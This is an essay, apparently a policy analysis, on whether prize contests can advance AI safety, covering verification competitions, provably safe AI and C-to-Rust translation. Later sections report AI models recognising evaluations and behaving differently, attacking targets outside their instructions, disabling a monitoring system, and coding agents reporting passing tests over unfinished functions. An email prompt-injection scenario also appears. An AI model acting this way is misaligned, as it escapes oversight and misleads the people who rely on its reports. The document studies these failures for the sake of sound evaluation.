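Unlike passing a set of tests, a formal proof also covers the inputs an attacker would choose, as long as the specification describes them. A proof may take years to find, but checking it is routine because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A program small enough for experts to inspect can do the checking, so the organisers have to trust the program and the specification, but not the entrant or any AI model the entrant used.

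### How SV-COMP scores software

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has run every year since 2012. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest edition, which evaluated 74 verification tools. The main part had 36,402 tasks, each consisting of a C program, a property and the expected answer. There were six properties, such as "the program always finishes" and "the program never reads memory it should not". For each task, a tool had 15 minutes of processor time to decide whether the property held, and it could also give up.

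| Tool's answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds | +2 | −32 |
| The property fails | +1 | −16 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

In many categories, a right answer earns points only if the tool also supplies a witness, which is evidence that a separate program can confirm. A witness for a failure describes how to reach the error, and a witness for a proof usually lists facts that remain true each time the program being verified repeats a loop. In 2026 the organisers cut the time allowed for checking a proof witness from 15 minutes to five, to encourage evidence that is much easier to check than the original problem. Checking already takes fairly little processor time, averaging about 10 seconds per run, compared with more than four minutes for a verification run.

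The witness formats don't cover memory safety or many programs that use arrays, so in those cases a tool can still earn full points for reporting that a property holds without evidence. The checkers also make mistakes, and the organisers often have to decide by a vote among the checkers whether a witness is correct.

These were the top three tools over all the C tasks, out of a maximum score of 60,609:

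| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker solved about 5,000 more tasks than the winner and made fewer mistakes. It came second because the organisers give each category equal weight, however many tasks it contains. That is a defensible way to reward versatility, but a buyer who mostly cares about one kind of program should look at the results for that category.

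SV-COMP's penalties can be severe. Infer, which Meta developed to find bugs quickly in everyday programming, scored −131,447 in the largest category, where the maximum was 23,331. Programmers can tolerate many false alarms from such a tool, but SV-COMP scores every answer as a claim of certainty.

### A property of a very small neural network

Neural networks need different methods because their behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, not on instructions that somebody wrote. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain the most widely studied property, local robustness, in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A classifier is locally robust around an input if it gives the right answer for every input within a set distance of it. For a photograph of a stop sign, this could mean that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels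 never makes the classifier label it as a different sign.

The following network, adapted from one of their examples, looks at the brightness of only two pixels, *x₁* and *x₂*:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)*

*h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)*

*score = h₁ + h₂ − 1*

A positive score means "stop sign". If *x₁* is 0.8 and *x₂* is 0.2, then *h₁* is 1, *h₂* is 0.6 and the score is 0.6. The task is to prove that the score stays positive if each pixel changes by up to 0.2, so that *x₁* ranges from 0.6 to 1 and *x₂* from 0 to 0.4.

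The method that needs the least computation works out the range of each quantity in turn. Here *h₁* is at least 0.6 and *h₂* is at least 0.2, so the score is at least −0.2, which doesn't settle whether the property holds. This bound is too loose because *h₁* is lowest when *x₂* is 0 and *h₂* is lowest when *x₂* is 0.4, and no picture can have both values. A more careful method tracks how *h₁* and *h₂* depend on *x₂*. Because *h₁* and *h₂* are positive throughout the region, *x₂* cancels out and the score is exactly 2*x₁* − 1, which is at least 0.2. This proves the property for infinitely many pictures without running the network on any of them.

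If each pixel could change by 0.4, the property would fail. The score is −0.2 when *x₁* is 0.4 and *x₂* is 0.2, and anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network.

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier can divide the region into pieces and try again on each. In this example, even the fast method succeeds after the verifier cuts the range of *x₂* into four. With large networks, the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the verifier may run out of time.

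### VNN-COMP and its 2026 results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested such tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, including aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection and image recognition. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost, and whoever proposed a group of problems set its time limits.

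A right answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no answer earned nothing. The best tool in each group received 100 and the others received a proportion of that, so the maximum total was 2,400. These are some of the 13 results:

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
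| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, and it came within 3 per cent of a tool with years of research behind it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46 per cent of the problems, so almost half of them no longer help to separate the best tools.

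VNN-COMP supplies the networks, so entrants cannot submit a useless network that is easy to prove robust. For example, a network that answers "stop sign" to every picture is locally robust around every stop sign. If an agency paid developers for robust networks, it would also have to score how useful the networks are. One suitable measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved it robust. One of the 2026 networks classified 83.5 per cent of small test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent.

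Neither competition pays the large prizes of a grand challenge. Huawei offered a total of €5,000 for one small SV-COMP category, and VNN-COMP has invited sponsors to fund cash prizes. Several organisers also belong to competing teams. That is tolerable in a research community where anyone can rerun the tests, but an agency offering millions would need independent organisers.

### How often must a guess be right?

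Suppose a tool cannot solve a problem and guesses, with probability *p* of being right. Guessing pays on average if:

*p × reward > (1 − p) × penalty*

or, rearranged:

*p > penalty ÷ (reward + penalty)*

In SV-COMP, a guess gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above 32 ÷ 34, or about 94.1 per cent, whether it claims that a property holds or fails. In VNN-COMP the threshold is 150 ÷ 160, or about 93.8 per cent. Guessing by coin toss would lose many points under either rule, but a well-informed guess might not.

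The real threshold in VNN-COMP can be lower because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. A tool that claims a property fails has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers run. A tool that claims a property holds supplies no proof, and it loses points only if somebody else finds a valid counterexample. If rivals expose half of all false claims and the other half earn 10 points each, a guess has to be right only 87.5 per cent of the time to break even.

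A tool can gain more points from such guessing than it loses, as SobolBox did. It searches for the extreme outputs of a network by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned points for 204 of them and made only two recorded errors of any kind. Before the scores were scaled, it gained 2,040 points from these answers and lost at most 300 for the errors.

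The penalty would have to exceed 990 points for a guess that is right 99 per cent of the time to lose points on average. That would be very harsh on careful teams, since even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. There may also be a limit on how many points a tool can lose. Another tool, Agate, gave 955 wrong answers after a late bug and still finished on zero, so the organisers apparently do not carry negative scores from one group of problems to the next. If so, once a tool's score in a group falls below zero, further wrong guesses there would not lower its total.

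Requiring a proof would solve the problem more cleanly, because entrants would earn nothing for an unproven guess. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

Rounding causes a different kind of dispute. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. In 2026 a counterexample whose output missed by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points, but the organisers no longer counted it against a rival's proof. A buyer would also be concerned that, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), existing techniques for neural networks cannot certify the software that actually runs. The researchers therefore wrote test problems in ordinary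 C code, for networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### The gap to large language models

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems involve changing a single pixel. Language models use a more complicated design called a transformer. The competition's main transformer problems involve two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify only about 60 per cent of small images correctly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proposers made these networks shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is far from the largest language model, has about 500 times as many parameters as the image classifier and 900,000 times as many as these transformers.

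Memory is one obstacle, since the standard methods keep all of a network's parameters and their own calculations on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the work over two processors and nearly halved the peak memory on each, but this version gave much looser bounds on deeper networks. A second version kept the bounds identical and saved 34 to 39 per cent of the memory. These savings are useful but tiny compared with the gap.

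More memory would not solve the problem of having too many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten fragments. A verifier that could only run the model and check its answers might have to try every one. The alternative is to verify a restricted set of inputs with a structure that a proof can use, such as commands in a fixed format.

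"Within a set distance" also has no clear meaning for text, because one added "not" can reverse a sentence. A VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP uses one possible definition. Its proposers took questions such as requests for medical advice, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those numbers. The tool has to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Such a proof could be useful for a filter that screens questions to a chatbot, but it doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

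### Contests where a program checks every proof

Other contests already use proof checkers. In the SAT Competition, programs decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A program can show that the answer is yes by giving a combination that works, but it needs a proof to show that the answer is no. The SAT Competition (2026) provides documentation for two proof checkers, VeriPB and CakePB, which make a "no" answer almost as easy to score as a "yes".

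A newer example is better.codes, which the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced in August. Many blockchain systems depend on short cryptographic proofs that a long computation was done correctly. Designers aim for 128 bits of security, which roughly means that a false proof has at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being accepted, but part of the mathematics behind that figure is still conjecture. Entrants use their own AI agents to increase the number of proven bits for one exactly defined problem.

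The organisers stated the theorem in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, and entrants may change only the proof and the number of bits. A program confirms that the theorem still matches the official statement, since otherwise an entrant could prove an easier theorem that looks similar. Lean's kernel, its small core, then checks each logical step of the proof, so no judge has to understand the argument.

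The score also credits partial progress, which is rare in mathematics. Each accepted proof goes into a public repository for everyone to build on. That probably speeds up the work, but it makes a large final prize hard to award fairly, because most of the winning team's 128 bits may come from other teams' proofs. An agency using this format could instead pay for each bit gained.

AI has made proofs much easier to obtain. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about how well computers can approximate the best solution to a problem. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts the same day and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026). No panel of judges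 could read hundreds of proofs carefully before an award ceremony, but a computer can check them all if the entrants write them in a language like Lean.

At this speed, a company with an unreleased model might claim in a week all the prize money an agency had set aside for several years of human effort. The agency would be safer offering many small prizes and adding harder problems over time.

AI models can also write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) reports tests on 12,504 specifications. Standard models succeeded on 82 per cent of those in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Today's models would presumably do much better. But in every case, somebody had already written the specification.

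### The proposals for provably safe AI

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that people should run powerful AI systems only with a proof that the systems meet human requirements. In their proposal, an untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, and secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. People would not have to understand how the AI works, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

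David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the parts of such a system in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm. For an AI controlling an electricity network, the world model would describe how power flows, and the specification might say that no line may overheat.

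Britain's ARIA backed these ideas with £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI's decisions before they take effect. It relies on push funding, including, by 2026, its money for cyber attackers and defenders. Software is a sensible place to start because the environment it runs in is much easier to describe than a hospital or a city.

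### Is the hard part the proof or the specification?

Critics of these proposals argue that getting the specification and the world model right is harder than producing the proof. A proof guarantees only that the system meets its specification within the world model. If either is wrong, a system with a valid proof can still be dangerous.

VNN-COMP has small-scale examples of this. In one benchmark, tools have to prove that a neural network controller keeps a drone stable. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a second neural network trained to imitate them. A tool can therefore prove that the controller stabilises the imitation, which may behave differently from a real drone in a gust of wind. In another benchmark, on power networks, the changes in electricity demand "[do] not exactly match physical laws".

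A more accurate model would help, but Yu (2026) surveyed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not show that a model is safe. A small mistake in an observation or a memory can lead to an unsafe decision, and the mistake can persist when the system learns from the result.

Writing the specification may be harder still. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately describes current tools as verifying "properties" rather than "specifications". A medical classifier ought to have local robustness, for example, but that is a small part of giving good medical advice. For a general assistant, good advice depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

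*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a theorem about deciding which AI agents to allow, which implies that a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. This theoretical limit is not a serious objection to a contest, because the organisers can require entrants to build systems whose safety they can prove.

Supporters have three main replies, one of which is to begin with narrow systems. "Never reads memory outside its own data" is a short specification that applies to almost every program, and meeting it is one reason for proposals to translate old C code into Rust. A collision-avoidance system or an electricity controller also has far fewer relevant outcomes than a chatbot.

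Another reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes its own uncertainty. An engineer can prove that a drone is stable in any wind up to 50 kilometres an hour, measure the wind in flight, and have a simpler controller land the drone if the wind exceeds that limit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and detect and correct deviations as they work. This is a research agenda, although parts of it have worked in earlier studies.

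The third reply is that testing has the same problem. A tester also has to decide what counts as a failure, and often does so case by case without writing the rule down. A formal specification at least lets other people examine the rule before anyone relies on it.

These replies are convincing for software and for controllers with a limited job, but much weaker for general assistants. An agency could reasonably run a proof contest for a cryptographic library today, though it would struggle to write rules for proving that a chatbot is trustworthy.

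### Could writing specifications be a contest?

Even a simple specification can contain a serious gap. The table shows three attempts to specify a program that sorts a list of numbers, and which of four programs would satisfy each.

| Specification | Sorts correctly | Returns the list unchanged | Returns an empty list | Replaces every number with the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
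| The output is in order and has the same length | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The output is in order and has the same numbers, each as often as before | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the third specification excludes all the bad programs. An AI model that had to satisfy only the first could return an empty list every time and still provide a valid proof.

Organisers could turn this into a contest by preparing a secret collection of good and bad programs. Entrants would write specifications from a plain description of the task. They would gain points for each bad program their specification excluded and lose points for each good program it excluded, since otherwise a specification that excluded everything would win. The bad programs would serve as planted flaws, and a proof checker could do most of the scoring.

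Live opponents would make it a stronger test. After the specifications were frozen, attackers would try to write a program that came with a valid proof but did something its users would clearly reject. A human jury would decide whether each program met that standard, which is much easier than judging a whole specification. A specification that survived could still have a gap that nobody thought to exploit.

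## Can a contest get insecure software rewritten in safer languages?

A contest could reward teams for translating old software into a safer language, because a compiler can confirm that the new version is free of one large class of flaws. It is much harder to confirm that the new version still does what the old one did. The two main American projects, DARPA's TRACTOR programme and the Great Refactor proposal, rely on push funding instead of prizes.

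### Memory-safety flaws

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. The languages C and C++ permit such flaws because they give programmers direct control over memory addresses and do not check that each use of an address is valid. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives the example of a password check, which looks roughly like this in C:

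```c
char typed[8];
int allowed = 0;
strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, secret) == 0) allowed = 1;
if (allowed) unlock();
```

The first line reserves eight bytes for the password, and the third copies in whatever the user typed, however long it is. If an attacker types something longer, the extra characters can overwrite the memory that holds *allowed*. Any value except zero counts as "yes", so the program unlocks without the right password.

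Rust, a newer language, stores the length of a piece of text along with the text, and stops a program that tries to write past the end of an array. It also gives each block of memory a single owner, and the compiler rejects code that could use the block after the program has released it. Programmers can bypass these rules in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as calling C code, but most Rust code has no such sections.

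A common estimate is that memory-safety flaws make up about 70 per cent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, cites a Microsoft presentation and applies the figure to critical systems such as Windows and Chrome. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry, 2025) relies on a 2020 article by Alex Gaynor, and describes the figure in one place as a share of all vulnerabilities and in another as a share of critical ones. The figure is probably about right for large, heavily attacked products, but the share in a small library could be quite different.

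### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) programme aims to automate the translation and match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer, according to the agency's *TRACTOR* page. DARPA (2024) noted when it announced the programme that the Defense Department has long-lived systems that depend disproportionately on languages like C.

Six teams started work in June 2025. DARPA pays them in advance. One group of four universities received $5 million, as Barrett-Wilt (2025) reported in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. TRACTOR has no prize for the best translator, but it does have other features of a grand challenge, including a common test and an independent evaluator, MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Outsiders can download the tests and try their own tools on them.

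*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists the laboratory's four measures, roughly in order of importance: correctness, safety, "idiomaticity" (whether the code reads like normal Rust) and performance. So far the laboratory has released two sets of small programs and three larger projects. It gives teams some of the small programs six months before an evaluation and keeps others hidden.

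On the first set, the six teams passed 82.2 per cent of cases on average, with a range from 48.0 to 98.7 per cent, according to Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026, in *ORBIT*). Translating libgit2, a roughly 100,000-line library version of the Git program for tracking changes to code, was a much harder test. DARPA's evaluators found that only the team behind the tool ACTOR produced anything close to a correct translation, according to ACTOR's developers (Schesch and Ernst, 2026, in *Agentic C to Rust translation*).

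Schesch and Ernst also compared ACTOR with C2Rust, an older rule-based tool that uses no AI. ACTOR passed 325 of 338 TRACTOR cases and C2Rust passed 204. However, 128 of the cases are configurations of a single cryptographic program, and C2Rust failed all of them because of one inconsistency in the original code. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust led by 204 to 197. Contest organisers would therefore have to decide whether to count such a program once or 128 times, which could change the winner.

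C2Rust's lead would matter little to a buyer who wants security. About 70 per cent of the lines it produced were unsafe, so its Rust code mostly kept C's dangers. About half of ACTOR's lines were unsafe, largely because the tests require translated libraries to work with existing C programs.

Intel's team instead banned unsafe code from its main translation. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes using an AI model to translate about 112,000 lines of a libgit2 command-line program without running any tests during the translation. The result compiled, but several commands crashed immediately and some file functions were empty. An engineer working with an AI assistant then spent about eight hours and $6.50 on repairs, after which the program completed its official benchmark script. That is cheap, though the script covers only part of what the program does.

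AI has quickly become better at translating code. On *CRUST-Bench*, a set of 100 C projects, the best model tested in 2025 solved 15 per cent of the tasks, or 37 per cent when given its errors and allowed to try again. In 2026, translations by Farrukh and colleagues' ORBIT passed the tests for 22 of 24 mostly larger projects from the same set. ACTOR's translations passed for 56 of 87 projects without access to the tests and for 82 with access.

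Faulty benchmark tests caused some of ACTOR's failures. Schesch and Ernst had already excluded 13 projects with faulty tests, and they found another 21 whose tests expected something the C program did not do. An agency would need to audit its own tests just as carefully before awarding money based on the results.

### The Great Refactor

Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed the Great Refactor in August 2025 in a collection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They want to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million over five years. They would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation.

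The proposal is for a focused research organisation rather than a prize. Such an organisation is a non-profit with a single technical goal and a limited life. The government would provide $50–75 million, perhaps tied to milestones, and industry would provide much of the rest. Bradley and Sastry considered other arrangements, including another DARPA project, but thought an independent body could recruit better staff, raise private money and change direction as AI improved.

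The Great Refactor's budget comes to $1 per line of code. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by traditional means, or $1,000 a line. Intel's AI translation of libgit2 cost about 2 cents a line before testing and repairs. If those figures are roughly right, the Great Refactor would spend most of its money on checking the translations and persuading people to use them.

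Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability causes an average of $4.8 million in losses, that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, and that 70 per cent involve memory safety. For these assumptions to produce $2 billion, the code would need to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or one in every thousand lines. The savings would be much smaller if the chosen libraries had far fewer vulnerabilities.

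By March 2026, Bradley had won grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding the non-profit. This is well short of a $100 million programme, but most proposals achieve less.

A prize for translated code would probably not have been enough anyway, because maintainers have to adopt the new version and keep it working. Adoption is possible. ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that ISRG's memory-safe version of sudo, the command that gives a user administrator powers, became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025. A contest could hold back part of each prize until the project's maintainers had switched to the new version.

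### What would a translation contest have to score?

| Measure | Can a program check it? | How an entrant could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | Yes | Leave difficult functions empty |
| It passes the tests | Yes | Write code that handles only the known tests |
| It behaves like the original | Only for the inputs tried | Ignore rare inputs |
| It contains little unsafe code | Yes, but not whether the unsafe code was necessary | Add safe code that does nothing, to lower the percentage |
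| It is fast enough | Yes, with repeated runs | Leave out slow features |
| Maintainers can read it | Partly | Turn off the style checker's warnings |

Empty functions are a problem in translated code. Farrukh and colleagues found that an ordinary coding agent could report a successful build and passing tests after translating only 64.4 per cent of the functions and 3.0 per cent of the test cases. Some models replaced the marker for an unfinished function with a "to do" comment without finishing the function. Organisers should therefore run their own tests rather than rely on the entrant's.

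#### Does it behave like the original?

The original program supplies the right answers, so a computer can check a translation by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. This is a great advantage over most AI safety contests, but the comparison catches only the defects that those inputs reveal. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) generated new inputs for translations from eleven AI systems and found 160 defects in 126 translations. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of those translations. In 81 of the 86, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that revealed the defect.

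Some of the defects were obvious once someone looked. One translation of *tail*, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. Another system, VERT, used a formal checker that should have compared the programs mathematically, but the comparison did not run in any of its 90 recorded passes.

TRACTOR's hidden tests also missed some defects. Hassnain examined 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed the hidden tests. Many of these defects were minor, with 14 of the 26 translations differing from the original only in how they read numbers. But a contest that promised "identical behaviour" and judged entries by these tests would have paid for all 26.

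Organisers can measure how much their tests miss by planting bugs in translations that appear correct. When Hassnain did this, the tests caught between 20 and 91 per cent of the planted bugs, depending on the system, so the translations probably contain more real defects than the tests found. An agency could set a minimum catch rate for its own tests before the contest opens.

Copying the original exactly also conflicts with making it safe. A perfect copy of the password program would let in some people who typed an overlong password. TRACTOR generally expects a translation to match what the compiled C program does, but its automatic scoring currently excludes inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no result. Hassnain also left them out. The excluded inputs include many that an attacker would choose, so a contest needs a separate rule for them, such as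 requiring the program to stop with an error.

#### Safe, fast and readable

Lincoln Laboratory counts the operations that require unsafe code. This is better than counting lines because an entrant cannot improve the score by adding safe lines. But the laboratory still cannot tell automatically whether the unsafe code was necessary. In one case, a team wrote a safe function, then an unsafe wrapper that did the same work and never called the safe function.

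Banning all unsafe code can also backfire. C2SaferRust, a tool that uses AI to clean up C2Rust's output, often changed how functions receive their data. The code became safer, but other C programs could no longer use it, and the number of TRACTOR cases passed fell from 204 to 154.

Speed is easier to measure. TRACTOR's evaluators run the programs in random order to reduce the effect of the computer's state on the timings. They should time only translations that work, because a translation that leaves out a feature can run faster simply by doing less.

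To assess readability, the laboratory combines automatic style warnings with human reviewers, who score six aspects of the code from 1 to 5. It has found translations with relevant warnings switched off for an entire project, which the automatic score could not distinguish from a justified exception.

Adding all these scores together would be a mistake, because a program that did nothing could score well on most of them. I think a better contest would require translations to pass the hidden tests and run fast enough, rank those that qualify by how little unsafe code they contain, and have human reviewers reject any unreadable finalists.

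### Could a contest remove a class of flaws from AI systems?

The Rust compiler prevents memory flaws by making programs follow strict rules, rather than by trying every input, and it rejects some harmless programs as a result. Organisers can therefore score the absence of memory flaws by forbidding unsafe code and compiling the program, although they also have to trust the compiler and any libraries the program uses. They have no comparable way to score the absence of all flaws. Memory-safe software can still give the wrong answer, and Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to turn to other weaknesses.

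For an AI system, the closest equivalent is probably a guarantee that no outside text can trigger a forbidden action. Suppose an email assistant can make payments. Its developer could have one model plan the task from the user's request alone. A second model would read the emails but could return only a date or a name. Ordinary software would block any payment whose amount or recipient came from an email. A program could then check that no route leads from an email to a payment, without testing every possible email. The organisers would also have to score usefulness.

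The comparison fails when the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. No honest user needs a buffer overflow, but many people would like an assistant to pay the invoice in an email. The developer can block all such payments and lose a useful feature, or allow some, in which case somebody has to decide which invoices are genuine. Even with payments blocked, a hostile email could make the second model return the wrong date for a meeting. Wallach similarly points out that attackers can still inject commands into ordinary software written in memory-safe languages.

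This approach also restricts only the software around the model. Nobody knows a rule for a model's weights that would prevent deception or bad medical advice the way Rust's rules prevent buffer overflows. An agency could reasonably offer a prize for assistants in which outside text cannot trigger a payment, but it should describe the winner as safe only from that kind of attack.

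## Which safety goals resist the contest format?

Resistance to jailbreaks is one of the easier AI safety goals to turn into a contest. Honesty, the prevention of biological misuse, and oversight of systems more capable than their overseers are much harder, and interpretability is somewhere in between. A goal suits a contest if it passes four tests:

- The agency can state in advance what counts as success.
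- Judges can check each entry at reasonable cost.
- Entrants cannot fake success by optimising for the score.
- The agency can publish the test and the results without causing serious harm.

DARPA's desert race passed all four tests. Anyone could see whether a vehicle had finished the course, and a team could finish only by building a vehicle that drove itself. For AI systems, the third test is the hardest to pass, because developers train the systems to score well and some systems can detect when they are being evaluated.

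### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score normally rises with the quality it stands for, but someone who works hard enough to raise the score will eventually find ways that don't improve the quality, or that even damage it.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and better prediction usually brings better answers. One test added "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions. An example was "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered roughly at random, but many larger ones, which were better at predicting text, chose answers like "dog" and did worse than random guessing.

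Suppose an agency ranks models on 1,000 questions of this sort, of which only 50 contain "not". A model that ignores "not" picks the familiar answer with probability *q*. It is then right on a share *q* of the ordinary questions and 1 − *q* of the others:

*score = 0.95 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)*

| Chance of picking the familiar answer | Overall score | Accuracy on questions with "not" |
|---|---|---|
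| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 90% | 86% | 10% |

The model with the best score handles the word "not" worst. That would matter a great deal in a safety contest, because an instruction not to delete any files might make a model more likely to delete them. The agency could set a separate minimum score for questions containing "not", but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

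Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines behavioural scores because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, which is the behaviour a buyer wants to predict.

To see how this could change a ranking, suppose that models always behave well when they recognise a test. If a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and misbehaves in a share *f* of the others, then:

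*measured failure rate = (1 − a) × f*

Two hypothetical models behave well whenever they recognise a test. Model A recognises 90 per cent of the tests and misbehaves in 4 per cent of the others, so its measured failure rate is 0.4 per cent. Model B recognises 20 per cent and misbehaves in 1 per cent of the others, so its measured rate is 0.8 per cent. Model A wins, although it would misbehave four times as often in real use. If the agency repeated the contest every year, it would reward developers whose models were good at spotting tests.

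A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its safety score too low as well as too high. OpenAI has pointed out that a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions.

The best evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At the maximum setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI compares such tests to ones that a model has already seen in training.

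These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that evaluation awareness was significant and that the models did not always put it into words. In an earlier report, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often shown awareness of being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

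A dispute about Astra shows how hard such scores are to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task would attack a target outside its instructions. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. A critic replied in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't refute the result. OpenAI reports that most of this reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about how the trap worked.

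The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra differently, with a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules explicitly excluded it. A contest that used only OpenAI's test would have given a perfect score to a model that misbehaved in 12 per cent of runs under one version of the institute's rules. Astra suspected, correctly, that the targets were not real, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour.

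Tests based on real work may be harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both models produce the next step. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, far below the rate in Apollo's tests. It did something seriously objectionable, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 cases, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol in the main serious category.

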